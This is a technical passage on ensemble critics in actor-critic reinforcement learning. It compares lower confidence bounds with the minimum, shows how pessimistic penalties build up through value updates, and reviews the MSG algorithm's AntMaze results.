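The LCB and the minimum can differ a lot on the same set of estimates. Suppose nine critics value an action at 10 and the tenth values it at 20. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 3, so an LCB with $\beta=1$ gives 8, which is below every critic's estimate. The minimum is 10. If the tenth critic's estimate is 0 instead, the LCB gives 6 and the minimum gives 0. The standard deviation treats high and low outliers alike, so raising one critic's estimate can lower the LCB, though it can never lower the minimum. When nine critics give the same estimate, raising the tenth further above them lowers the LCB whenever $\beta$ exceeds 1/3.

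### A fixed weight in a growing ensemble

If the errors are independent and normal, the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}\;\frac{\Gamma(N/2)}{\Gamma((N-1)/2)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Disagreement starts low because the critics' deviations are measured from their own mean, and in a small ensemble that mean moves towards whatever errors the critics happened to make. As $N$ grows, the mean settles and $s$ approaches $\sigma$.

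| Critics $N$ | Penalty, LCB with $\beta=1$ | Penalty, minimum | $\beta$ that matches the minimum on average | $\beta$ that guarantees an LCB no higher than the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.56σ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.72σ | 0.85σ | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.84σ | 1.16σ | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.92σ | 1.54σ | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.96σ | 1.87σ | 1.94 | 4.36 |
| 100 | 0.99σ | 2.51σ | 2.53 | 9.95 |
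| 500 | 1.00σ | 3.04σ | 3.04 | 22.34 |

Going from two critics to ten at a fixed $\beta$ raises the penalty by 64%, so a weight tuned on two critics gives noticeably more pessimistic estimates in a larger ensemble. Going from ten critics to 100 raises the penalty by only another 8%, while the penalty from taking the minimum grows by 63%. The expected penalty of an LCB stays below $\beta\sigma$ for any number of critics.

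More critics also make the penalty steadier. With two critics, $s$ is half the gap between their noisy estimates, and its standard deviation is 76% of its average. With ten, this falls to 24%. Two estimates can therefore be close by chance and leave a badly estimated action almost unpenalised, which is much rarer with ten.

### Comparing weights between papers

The size of the penalty depends on the formula for the disagreement as well as the weight that multiplies it. Many statistics programs divide the sum of squares by $N-1$ instead of $N$, which makes the standard deviation larger by a factor of $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$, an increase of 41% for two critics and 5% for ten. The weight that reproduces the minimum of two critics is therefore 1 with a divisor of $N$ and 0.71 with a divisor of $N-1$. The divisor can depend on the software, since NumPy uses $N$ by default and PyTorch uses $N-1$.

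*IL-SOAR* (Viel, Viano and Cevher, 2025) uses two versions of the formula. The theoretical algorithm subtracts the square root of the summed squared deviations, while the neural-network version divides the sum by the number of critics before taking the root. Both appear to use a weight of 1, but in the notation used here the theoretical algorithm has $\beta=\sqrt{N}$, so with four critics its penalty is twice that of the neural-network version.

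Papers also differ in their signs and symbols. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) adds the disagreement term rather than subtracting it, so its weights of −4 and −8 correspond to $\beta=4$ and $\beta=8$ here. An and colleagues use $\beta$ for the weight on SAC's reward for random behaviour.

### The mean pairwise difference

Another way to measure disagreement is to average the gap between critics over every pair:

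$$\delta = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}|Q_i-Q_j|.$$

The difference between two independent normal errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so its average size is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.13\sigma$. Every pair has the same expected gap, so $\delta$, which averages the gaps over all pairs, has an expected size of about $1.13\sigma$ for any $N$.

Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, chose this measure partly for that reason. With two critics, a weight of 0.5 on $\delta$ subtracts half the gap and gives exactly the minimum. With more critics, the same weight keeps the expected penalty at 0.56σ. They use 0.5 as a starting value and adjust it during training. (Their appendix gives the average gap as $2\sigma/\pi$, which leaves out a square root, but the independence from $N$ holds either way.)

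There is a close link to REDQ, which takes the minimum of a random pair. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half their gap. Averaging this over all pairs gives

$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\min(Q_i,Q_j) = \mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta.$$

An LCB with a weight of 0.5 on the mean pairwise difference equals the average of all the pairwise minima, the variant that did much worse than REDQ on Ant in Chen and colleagues' experiments. This equality holds for any estimates, whether or not their errors are normal or independent.

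Werge and colleagues also use the mean pairwise difference, because outliers affect it less than they affect the standard deviation. With ten critics, both weights can be set so that the expected penalty on normally distributed errors is 0.56σ. If nine critics then agree and one differs from them by $D$, the penalty is $0.10D$ with the pairwise measure and $0.18D$ with the standard deviation. When the outlier is too high, it also raises the mean by $0.10D$, so the pairwise LCB stays at the value on which the other nine agree, while the LCB based on the standard deviation falls below it.

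### A weight that always reaches the minimum

An LCB that matches the minimum on average is still higher in some cases. To prevent this, $\beta$ must be at least $\sqrt{N-1}$. This follows from Samuelson's inequality, which limits how far any one number in a set can lie from the mean.

Suppose the lowest estimate is $x$ below the mean. The other $N-1$ estimates must then lie above the mean by a total of $x$, and the sum of their squared deviations is smallest when each is above it by $x/(N-1)$. So

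$$N s^2 \;\ge\; x^2 + (N-1)\Big(\frac{x}{N-1}\Big)^2 = \frac{N}{N-1}\,x^2, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad x \le \sqrt{N-1}\;s.$$

If nine estimates are 10 and one is 0, their mean is 9 and their standard deviation is 3, so the lower confidence bound falls to 0 only when the weight $\beta$ reaches 3.

Such lopsided sets of estimates are rare when the errors are normal, so the guarantee usually penalizes much more than taking the minimum does. For ten critics, $\beta=3$ gives an expected penalty of 2.77σ, against 1.54σ for the minimum. For 100 critics, the guarantee raises the expected penalty to 9.9σ, against 2.5σ for the minimum.

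Viel and colleagues use the inequality in a proof about learning from expert demonstrations. In their method, the critics estimate costs instead of rewards, so a low estimate encourages the agent to try an action rather than avoid it, but the algebra is the same. They first prove that, with enough critics, the minimum estimate is very likely to be at or below the value that an exact update would give. The mean minus a large enough multiple of the disagreement is at or below the minimum, so it is also very likely to be at or below that value.

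The proof requires $36\ln(|S||A|K/\delta)$ critics, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $K$ is the number of training rounds and $\delta$ is here the permitted chance of failure. For 100 states, 10 actions, 1,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 600 critics. The neural-network version uses four critics and $\beta=1$, less than the $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$ that the inequality requires, and it caps the disagreement at a level chosen for each task. It still improved on the methods it was added to. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the same bound to language models in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They also found that a far smaller weight, about 0.1, worked better in practice.

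Large weights are not always a mistake, though. Ghasemipour and colleagues used weights of 4 and 8, both above $\sqrt{3}$, so with four critics their LCB was never higher than the minimum. With 64 critics, a weight of 8 is just above 7.94, the level that guarantees this. They applied these weights only in the actor's objective and trained the critics on unpenalized targets, so the penalty didn't enter the targets for earlier states.

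### Correlated critics

All the figures so far assume that the critics err independently. Now suppose that every pair of critics has the same correlation $\rho$, between 0 and 1. Each error can then be split into a part common to all the critics and a part of its own:

$$e_i = \sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\big),$$

where $Z_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ are independent standard normal draws. The common part, $Z_0$, moves all the estimates up or down together. It changes the mean and the minimum equally and has no effect on the gaps between critics. Only the individual parts produce disagreement, and their standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The expected penalty therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, whether it comes from a minimum, a standard deviation or a mean pairwise difference.

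| Expected penalty of the minimum | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.9$ | $\rho=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 critics | 0.56σ | 0.40σ | 0.18σ | 0.06σ |
| 10 critics | 1.54σ | 1.09σ | 0.49σ | 0.15σ |
| 100 critics | 2.51σ | 1.77σ | 0.79σ | 0.25σ |

Ten critics correlated at 0.9 produce a smaller penalty than two independent critics. At that correlation, an ensemble needs 17 critics to exceed the penalty of an independent pair.

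Correlation between critics leaves the overestimation caused by the actor largely unchanged, because the shared error still makes some actions look better than they are and the actor favors actions with high estimates. In the earlier example, two actions are equally good and the agent picks the one whose minimum is higher. With ten independent critics, the resulting estimate of the state's value is 1.21σ too low. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9 on each action but are independent across actions, the estimate is about 0.06σ too high. The same algorithm with ten critics can therefore be far too pessimistic or almost unbiased, depending on a correlation that few papers report.

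Researchers sometimes describe this as a smaller effective ensemble size, the number of independent critics that would do the same job. For the mean, the job is to reduce noise. The variance of the mean is $\sigma^2\big(\rho + (1-\rho)/N\big)$, which makes the effective size

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Ten critics correlated at 0.9 average out noise about as well as 1.1 independent critics, and adding more critics can't raise this effective size above $1/\rho$, or 1.11. With normal errors, however, the penalty from taking the minimum grows without limit as critics are added. A single effective size therefore can't describe both the noise and the pessimism of an ensemble.

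### Where the correlation comes from

Critics trained on the same data share errors caused by chance results in that data. If the few recorded attempts at an action happened to go well, every critic will overvalue it. Training each critic on separate data would prevent this. Viel and colleagues' theoretical algorithm divides its experience among the critics in this way, but this makes each critic's errors larger.

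Shared targets are a second cause. In SAC-N and REDQ, every critic trains towards the same number for a given step. If that number is too high by 5, each critic learns to be too high by 5 and their disagreement stays the same. With independent targets, each critic uses its own estimate of the next state's value. Disagreement about the next state then carries over to the current one, so $s$ also reflects uncertainty about later steps.

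Ghasemipour and colleagues found that when all the networks in an ensemble share the LCB as their target, the final LCB can be higher than an estimate with no pessimism at all. They analysed very wide networks learning the value of a fixed policy. Each update computes a standard deviation, and the resulting penalty spreads to earlier states through the network's generalisation. But lowering a network's estimate in one place can raise it in another, so the penalty can become a bonus. This can't happen with independent targets, because the algorithm computes the standard deviation only at the end, and a standard deviation is never negative.

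In simulations with linear critics on small random problems, each with 25 steps of data, the penalty turned into a bonus for at least one state and action in 221 of 1,000 runs. The problems were artificial, so this count doesn't indicate how common the effect is in real tasks. The simulations do show that a positive $\beta$ in a shared target doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate.

### Errors that no weight can correct

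No weight can correct a mistake that all the critics share. Suppose a dataset contains a robot walking at various speeds, with higher rewards for walking faster. Ten similar critics may all extrapolate this trend to speeds at which the robot would fall over. If they all predict a value of 100, then $s=0$ and the LCB is 100 for every $\beta$. Taking the minimum of their predictions also gives 100.

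An and colleagues showed how something similar can happen close to the data. Suppose the critics agree about an action in the dataset, and near it each critic's estimate changes linearly, with a slope of length 1. After a step of length $k$ away from that action, the critics disagree only to the extent that their slopes point in different directions. If the cosine between any two slopes is at least $1-\varepsilon$, their algebra implies that

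$$s \le k\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}\,\varepsilon}$$

in every direction. In at least one direction the limit is lower still, by a factor of the square root of the number of action dimensions. For ten critics with cosines of at least 0.9, the disagreement is at most $0.3k$. A step along the average slope, meanwhile, raises the mean estimate by at least $0.95k$. An LCB with any $\beta$ up to 3 therefore goes up as well, and the actor moves that way even if the rise is an error of extrapolation. EDAC's answer is an extra training term that pushes the slopes apart.

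Ghasemipour and colleagues instead added a second source of caution that doesn't depend on disagreement among the critics. It lowers their estimates for actions the current policy would take and raises them for actions in the dataset. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this could be necessary when the data covered a narrow range of behaviour, such as recordings of an expert alone, since an ensemble trained without examples of bad actions has little basis for predicting how bad they are. It could also be necessary for Hopper and Walker2d, where a small departure from the recorded behaviour can make the robot fall.

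## How a small penalty accumulates through repeated value updates

The penalties calculated so far apply to a single update. But the critics learn the lowered target, and their lowered estimate then enters the target for the preceding state, where the algorithm subtracts the penalty again. A penalty that looks harmless in one update can therefore accumulate to many times its original size.

### The fixed point

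Suppose the policy is fixed and every target uses the next estimate minus a constant penalty $p$:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\big(\hat Q(s',a') - p\big).$$

The true value satisfies the same equation without $p$. So if the estimates are off by $e$ everywhere, one round of updates changes the error to $\gamma(e-p)$. The error stops changing when

$$e = \gamma(e-p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = -\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma}.$$

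With $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate settles 99 penalties below the true value.

An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a true value of $1/(1-0.99)=100$ with a discount factor of 0.99. If the critics scatter around their common target after each round with independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma=1$, taking the minimum of two critics subtracts 0.56 per update on average, and the estimate settles at about 44. Taking the minimum of ten subtracts 1.54, and the estimate settles at about −52.

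The target can also be written as $(r-\gamma p)+\gamma\hat Q(s',a')$, so a constant penalty has the same effect as cutting every reward by $\gamma p$. With ten critics the cut is 1.52, which is more than the reward itself, so the effective reward at every step is negative. The penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the reward per step.

For simplicity, this calculation keeps the disagreement constant and leaves out the maximisation over actions, which pushes estimates up. The last column of the table includes the maximisation for the earlier example of two equally good actions, where the agent picks the one with the higher minimum.

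| Critics $N$ | Estimate under a fixed policy | Estimate when choosing between two equal actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 156 |
| 2 | 44 | 90 |
| 3 | 16 | 58 |
| 5 | −15 | 22 |
| 10 | −52 | −20 |

The true value is 100 throughout. Overestimation accumulates the same way pessimism does, which is why a single critic ends up at 156 and some caution is useful.

### Why real runs can be milder or worse

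Disagreement usually falls as the agent gathers data, and the accumulated shift falls with it. To keep the fixed-policy estimate within 5 of the true value, $\sigma$ has to drop to about 0.09 with two critics and 0.03 with ten. The estimate recovers slowly, because even if the penalty vanished, each round of updates would remove only 1% of the remaining error, and halving it would take 69 rounds.

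How fast the shift builds up depends on how quickly the target network follows the critic. A common setting moves it 0.5% of the way towards the critic at each update. If the critic fits its targets quickly, half of the shift then appears within about 14,000 updates. That is 14,000 steps of experience at an update-to-data ratio of 1, but only 700 at a ratio of 20. This is consistent with the Ant experiments of Chen and colleagues, where taking the full minimum over more than three critics went wrong quickly at a ratio of 20.

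Disagreement among critics also tends to grow with the magnitude of the values they predict. Suppose the penalty is a fixed percentage of the estimate's magnitude. With a reward of 1 per step, a 1% penalty lowers the estimate from 100 to 50, where it stays. With a reward of −1 per step, the penalty makes a negative estimate more negative, which increases the next penalty. A 0.5% penalty then lowers the estimate from −100 to −198, a 1% penalty lowers it to −10,000, and with a penalty above 1.01% the estimate never settles.

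### When pessimistic updates converge, and to what

Real penalties differ from state to state. Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, derived a version of the fixed point that allows for this. Let $U_t$ be the true value minus the lower confidence bound (LCB) at step $t$ of a path, and $s_t$ the disagreement there. Then

$$U_t = u_t + \beta s_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U_{t+1}],$$

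where $u_t$ is the gap between the critics' target and their mean estimate. If the critics fit their targets exactly, $u_t=0$ and the underestimation is the discounted sum of all the penalties ahead. It obeys the same equation as a value, with penalties in place of rewards. A state where the critics agree perfectly can therefore still have a badly low estimate if the path from it leads through states where they don't.

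For the error to be zero everywhere, the mean estimate must satisfy the ordinary value equation and $\beta s_t$ must be zero at every step, which means that either the disagreement or the weight must be zero. Nauman and colleagues found that the disagreement of SAC's critics had not vanished after a million steps on the DeepMind Control Suite and on MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They also point out that once the mean is too low, any further penalty makes the error worse, so they argue for changing the weight during training.

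This is a strict condition for the estimates to be exactly right, and an agent can act well on estimates that are somewhat wrong. But the condition implies that the error caused by a fixed positive weight will not correct itself while the critics still disagree.

Whether the updates settle at all is a separate matter. Werge and colleagues put a learned weight $\kappa$ on the mean pairwise difference $\delta$ and prove convergence when

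$$|\kappa| < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma L}.$$

Here $L$ is the most that $\delta$ can change when no critic's estimate changes by more than 1. It is 2 for two critics and 1.11 for ten. With $\gamma=0.99$, the limits on the weight are 0.005 and 0.009, respectively. Taking the minimum of two critics corresponds to a weight of 0.5, about a hundred times the limit for two critics.

The published limit is so low because the proof adds the worst possible change in $\delta$ to the worst possible change in the mean, which gives an error factor of $\gamma(1+|\kappa|L)$ per update, but the two needn't occur together. If no critic's estimate changes by more than some amount, neither does their minimum, so with a fixed policy and a table of values the two-critic minimum shrinks errors by the usual factor $\gamma$. The same holds for any cautious weight up to 0.5, with any number of critics, because the summary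 is then a weighted average of the sorted estimates with no negative weights. Staying within the published limit is therefore enough for convergence but far from necessary.

The limit on the weight also leaves little room for correcting bias. At the limit, the penalties accumulate to only $\delta/L$, less than the disagreement at a single step. If cancelling the overestimation requires a larger weight, the theorem still caps the weight at the limit, and some bias remains. Werge and colleagues acknowledge that the proof relies on very wide networks and that disagreement in ordinary networks may behave less predictably. The updates can also converge to an inaccurate value, as with the ten-critic estimate of −52, which is a stable fixed point.

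### Uniform and uneven shifts

An error that lowers every value by the same amount, even by 50, does no harm, because it changes the actor's objective only by a constant and leaves the gradient unchanged.

Pessimism rarely produces an even shift, because critics disagree more about what they have seen less. Suppose a familiar route pays 1 per step and the critics' errors there have $\sigma=0.1$. A less explored route pays 1.2 per step, with $\sigma=0.3$. The accumulated estimates under the fixed-point formula are:

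| | Familiar route | Less explored route |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 100 | 120 |
| Minimum of two critics | 94 | 103 |
| Minimum of ten critics | 85 | 74 |

The agent still prefers the better route with two critics, but with ten it prefers the worse one. If it is learning online, it may then stop collecting the data that would show its mistake. In offline learning, the same pessimism protects the agent from routes that only look good, so an uneven shift isn't always harmful.

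Even a constant penalty can lower some value estimates more than others. In Hopper and Ant, the episode ends when the robot falls, so the target for that step is just the last reward, with no estimate of future value to penalise. In the example with a reward of 1 and $\sigma=1$, the estimated value with ten critics would be −52 for walking on and about 0 for ending the episode. An agent maximising these estimates would fall. With two critics, the estimate for walking on would be 44, and the agent would keep walking.

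### Shared and independent targets

In all these calculations, the critics train towards a shared, penalised target. With independent targets, critic $i$ trains towards $r+\gamma Q_i(s',a')$, and the penalty applies only when the critics' estimates are combined into a single value for the actor. Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the lower bound for both designs, and their formulas show how a shared target can turn the penalty into a bonus.

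The very wide networks in their proof fit every target exactly, and their estimates elsewhere depend linearly on those targets. Write $Q_i$ for critic $i$'s estimates at all the next state-action pairs in the data, and $y_i$ for its targets. One round of training gives

$$Q_i = C y_i + z_i.$$

The matrix $C$ describes generalisation, with each entry giving the change in one next-step estimate when one target rises by 1. The term $z_i$ is what remains of the critic's random starting weights after training. It averages to zero across critics and is the only source of disagreement between them in a single round.

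With independent targets, $y_i = R+\gamma Q_i$, where $R$ lists the rewards. Substituting this into the equation again and again gives $Q_i = S(CR+z_i)$, where $S=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$ carries effects back along the path. With shared targets, all critics get the same $y$, so their disagreement in every round is just the standard deviation of $z_i$. The algorithm subtracts it each time, and $S$ carries the subtractions back. For $\beta=1$, the final lower bounds are

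$$\text{independent: } SCR - \operatorname{std}(S z_i), \qquad \text{shared: } SCR - S\,\operatorname{std}(z_i).$$

The term $SCR$ is the estimate without pessimism. The two penalties differ only in the order of the steps. The independent version carries the errors back and then measures the spread, while the shared version measures the spread first. The bonus is possible because $C$, and therefore $S$, can have negative entries.

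For example, suppose the disagreement is 1 at a pair A and 2 at a pair B. Suppose also that B's value enters a target, that raising this target by 1 lowers the estimate at A by 0.8, as can happen when a fitted line pivots, and that there are no other links. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty at B lowers the target by 1.98, which raises the estimate at A by 1.58. A's own penalty subtracts only 1, so its "lower bound" ends up 0.58 above what the estimate would be without pessimism. If the targets were independent, and the leftover errors at A and B were too, A's penalty would be 1.87.

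The same formulas show that shared targets can be far too pessimistic. When $C$ has no negative entries, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, because the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. Suppose $C$ passes each value back one step, and the leftover errors at different steps are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shared penalty is then $\sigma(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=100\sigma$. The independent penalty is $\sigma\sqrt{1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots}$, or about $7\sigma$, because random errors along the path partly cancel within each critic. Independent targets therefore avoid most of the build-up in the fixed-point calculation, and a weight of 4 or 8 on them can give a smaller penalty than a weight of 1 on shared targets.

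It is much less clear how often the optimistic case occurs in practice. It appeared in 221 of 1,000 simulated runs, but those runs used a discount factor of only 0.5 and linear critics with more weights than data points. In a second toy problem, Ghasemipour and colleagues trained 64 small networks on data from a one-dimensional corridor with the middle section missing. The policy always moved right. As they should, critics with independent targets disagreed about states from which the policy would have to cross the gap and largely agreed about states beyond it. But shared targets also gave a reasonable lower bound in this problem. As the networks grew wider under the theorem's assumptions, the useful pattern of disagreement shrank, so the theorem doesn't describe ordinary networks closely.

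### The MSG algorithm

Ghasemipour and colleagues turned independent targets into an offline algorithm, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG). At each step it

1. draws a batch from the dataset and samples the actor's action in each next state;
2. trains each critic towards a target from its own target network;
3. adds, with a weight $\alpha$, the extra training term that favours recorded actions;
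4. updates the actor to raise $\mu-\beta s$, the LCB over all the critics.

For the first 50,000 steps, the actor copies the behaviour in the data. The versions with shared targets differ from MSG by two lines of code, so comparing them isolates the effect of sharing targets.

The main test was AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot, the Ant, must reach the far corner of a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. The data contain runs along arbitrary paths, so the agent has to join pieces of different paths, and value has to travel back from the goal through many updates. Scores are the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. The table compares MSG with the published results of two leading offline methods of the time, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL).

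| Maze and dataset | MSG, 64 critics | MSG, 4 critics | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 97.8 | 98.6 | 87.5 | 74.0 |
| Small, diverse | 81.8 | 76.6 | 62.2 | 84.0 |
| Medium, play | 89.6 | 83.0 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 88.6 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| Large, play | 72.6 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 15.8 |
| Large, diverse | 71.4 | 58.2 | 47.5 | 14.9 |

In the large mazes, performance improved steadily as the number of critics increased from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. Small ensembles could also do well but were more sensitive to the settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These results are direct evidence that a large, cautious ensemble need not be over-pessimistic. The scores slightly overstate MSG's performance, since they come from the best of eight settings for each task.

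With shared targets, both the LCB and the minimum failed completely in the medium and large mazes, whether they used 4 critics or 64. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran only two seeds per setting for these versions, compared with five for MSG, but a failure this complete is unlikely to be due to chance.

On the easier D4RL running tasks with four critics, the shared minimum matched MSG, while the shared LCB did worse than a single critic. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed the same. Going from 4 critics to 64 raises the expected penalty of the minimum from about $1.0\sigma$ to $2.3\sigma$ per update, and this penalty accumulates when the critics share targets. This experiment matches the fixed-point calculation better than any other in the paper.

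MSG's weakness is the amount of compute it needs. With 64 separate networks, training ran at 11% of the speed of a single-critic version. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried ensembles that need less compute. One of them, whose critics share all but their last layer, ran at 88% of the single-critic speed. These lighter ensembles were competitive on the running tasks but failed in the mazes under most settings. On RL Unplugged, another offline benchmark, MSG matched or beat the leading methods on every control task except humanoid running, with networks about a sixtieth the size of theirs.

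### What later work has confirmed and disputed

Other papers report the same failure on AntMaze. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) reports no score above zero there for SAC-N or EDAC, which both use the shared minimum. It lists MSG's average score as the best known at the time, but notes that MSG relies on copying the recorded behaviour for part of its training. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also gives SAC-N and EDAC a score of 0 on the medium and large mazes. Its own method, ReBRAC, scored 84.0 on one medium maze without a large ensemble, compared with the 85.9 it lists for MSG. Independent critics are therefore not the only way to solve these mazes.

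Researchers disagree about why shared targets work on the MuJoCo tasks but fail on AntMaze. Ghasemipour and colleagues had warned of too much optimism, while Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, attribute the failure to too much pessimism. Their method keeps the shared minimum for MuJoCo and switches to independent targets for AntMaze.

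Both explanations are consistent with a score of 0 and with the formulas above, but excess pessimism seems more likely in a maze. With a single reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma=0.99$, moving one step closer from 300 steps away raises the true value by only 0.0005. Small differences in accumulated penalty between directions could easily hide that increase. Comparing the critics' estimates with the returns the agent collects would help determine which explanation is right.

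Later work has used both approaches. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses MSG's arrangement, with independent targets and an LCB only in the actor's objective. Its method did much better on AntMaze than earlier methods with diffusion actors, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. The method changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the independent targets alone.

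*Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026), by contrast, trains ten critics on a shared pessimistic target for OGBench, a newer offline benchmark. It uses a pessimism coefficient of 0.5 on most tasks, including ant mazes, and 0 on mazes with a humanoid robot. The printed formula takes the square root of the summed squared deviations and divides by the number of critics, so a coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to $\beta\approx0.16$ in the notation used here. With independent normal errors and $\gamma=0.99$, this penalty would accumulate to about $14\sigma$, compared with $152\sigma$ when the target uses the minimum of ten critics.

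## What a lower confidence bound does in the actor's objective

A penalty in the actor's objective can't build up from one update to the next, as a penalty in the target can, because the critics aren't trained on it. It affects the critics only through the actions that the actor supplies for the targets and, in online learning, through the data that the agent collects.

### The actor's gradient

For a single state, let $\mu(a)$ and $s(a)$ be the mean and the disagreement of the critics' estimates for action $a$. An actor that maximises a lower confidence bound (LCB) shifts its action in the direction

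$$\nabla_a\big[\mu(a)-\beta s(a)\big] = \nabla_a\mu(a) - \beta\,\nabla_a s(a).$$

The first term points towards actions with higher average estimates, and the second towards actions that the critics agree on. A larger $\beta$ makes the second term stronger, and a negative $\beta$ makes it point towards actions that the critics disagree on.

The same gradient is a weighted average of the individual critics' gradients. Let $z_i=(Q_i-\mu)/s$ measure how far critic $i$ lies above the mean, in units of disagreement. Differentiating $s$ then gives

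$$\nabla_a\big[\mu-\beta s\big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-\beta z_i)\,\nabla_a Q_i.$$

The critics' weights in the actor's gradient add up to 1. They are equal when $\beta=0$, and critics with lower estimates get more weight when $\beta$ is positive. With two critics and $\beta=1$, the lower one gets all the weight, as in SAC. In larger ensembles, a critic whose estimate is more than $1/\beta$ standard deviations above the mean gets a negative weight, so the actor moves against that critic's gradient.

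This matters when one critic has a false peak. Suppose nine critics value the current action at 10, and their estimates fall by 1 per unit of movement in some direction. The tenth values it at 20, and its estimate rises by 30 per unit in that direction. The mean rises by 2.1, so an actor that follows the mean climbs the peak. The minimum falls by 1, so an actor that follows it moves slowly away. The LCB with $\beta=1$ falls by 7.2, because the tenth critic's weight is −0.2. If the tenth critic is right, an actor that follows the LCB moves quickly away from a good action.

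### An example with two actions

Suppose the critics' estimates for action A have a mean of 10 and a disagreement of 1, and those for action B have a mean of 12 and a disagreement of 3. The LCB is $10-\beta$ for A and $12-3\beta$ for B. These are equal at $\beta=1$, so the actor's objective favors B when $\beta$ is smaller than 1 and A when it is larger.

Taking the minimum leads to the same switch when the ensemble grows. The table gives the expected minimum, with 1 and 3 as the spread $\sigma$ of independent normal errors.

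| Actor's summary | A | B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 12 | B |
| LCB, $\beta=0.5$ | 9.5 | 10.5 | B |
| LCB, $\beta=1$ | 9 | 9 | neither |
| LCB, $\beta=2$ | 8 | 6 | A |
| Minimum of two | 9.44 | 10.31 | B |
| Minimum of three | 9.15 | 9.46 | B |
| Minimum of four | 8.97 | 8.91 | A |
| Minimum of ten | 8.46 | 7.38 | A |

Adding a fourth critic reverses the preference, although nothing about the actions has changed. The margin with four critics is only 0.06 on average, so a particular set of four could easily favour B. With ten critics, the margin is 1.08. Correlated errors delay the reversal, which takes eight critics if the correlation is 0.5.

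If actions can vary continuously between A and B, and the mean and the disagreement both rise linearly from A to B, the gradient towards B is $2-2\beta$ everywhere. The gradient changes sign at $\beta = 1$, so a small change in $\beta$ across that value can move the actor from one end to the other.

The preference also affects the targets. Suppose the target uses the minimum of ten critics. If the actor maximizes the minimum too, it picks A in the next state, and the target includes a value of about 8.46. If the actor maximizes the mean, as in REDQ, it picks B, and the target includes about 7.38. A less pessimistic actor can therefore make the critics' estimates more pessimistic, because it chooses actions with larger penalties.

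### The same preference online and offline

In online learning, a preference for A can sustain itself because critics agree more about actions that the agent has tried more often. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, disagreement about an action that appears $n$ times in the data is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

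Suppose the critics' disagreement about an action equals $30/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries, and the agent has tried A 900 times and B 100 times, which gives the disagreements of 1 and 3. With $\beta=1.5$, the LCB is 8.5 for A and 7.5 for B, so the agent picks A. Each further try of A makes the critics agree more about it, so its LCB rises towards its mean estimate of 10, while B's stays at 7.5. If the mean estimates don't change, 66 more tries of B would have made it the preferred action at the start, but it needs about 400 more once A's LCB is close to 10.

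An optimistic actor avoids this problem. With $\beta=-1$ it values A at 11 and B at 15, so it tries B. If B is worth 12, the agent keeps choosing it. If B is worth only 8, the new data lower its mean and the agent returns to A. In *Sample-efficient actor-critic algorithms in reinforcement learning*, Nauman (2025) similarly explains that agents correct overestimates by trying the overestimated actions, but may never correct underestimates. However, optimism also leads the agent to try poorly understood actions that are bad, such as ones that make a robot fall.

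In practice, the trap is more likely to slow a cautious agent's learning than to stop it. SAC chooses its actions partly at random, so it sometimes tries B, and neural networks learn something about B from similar actions.

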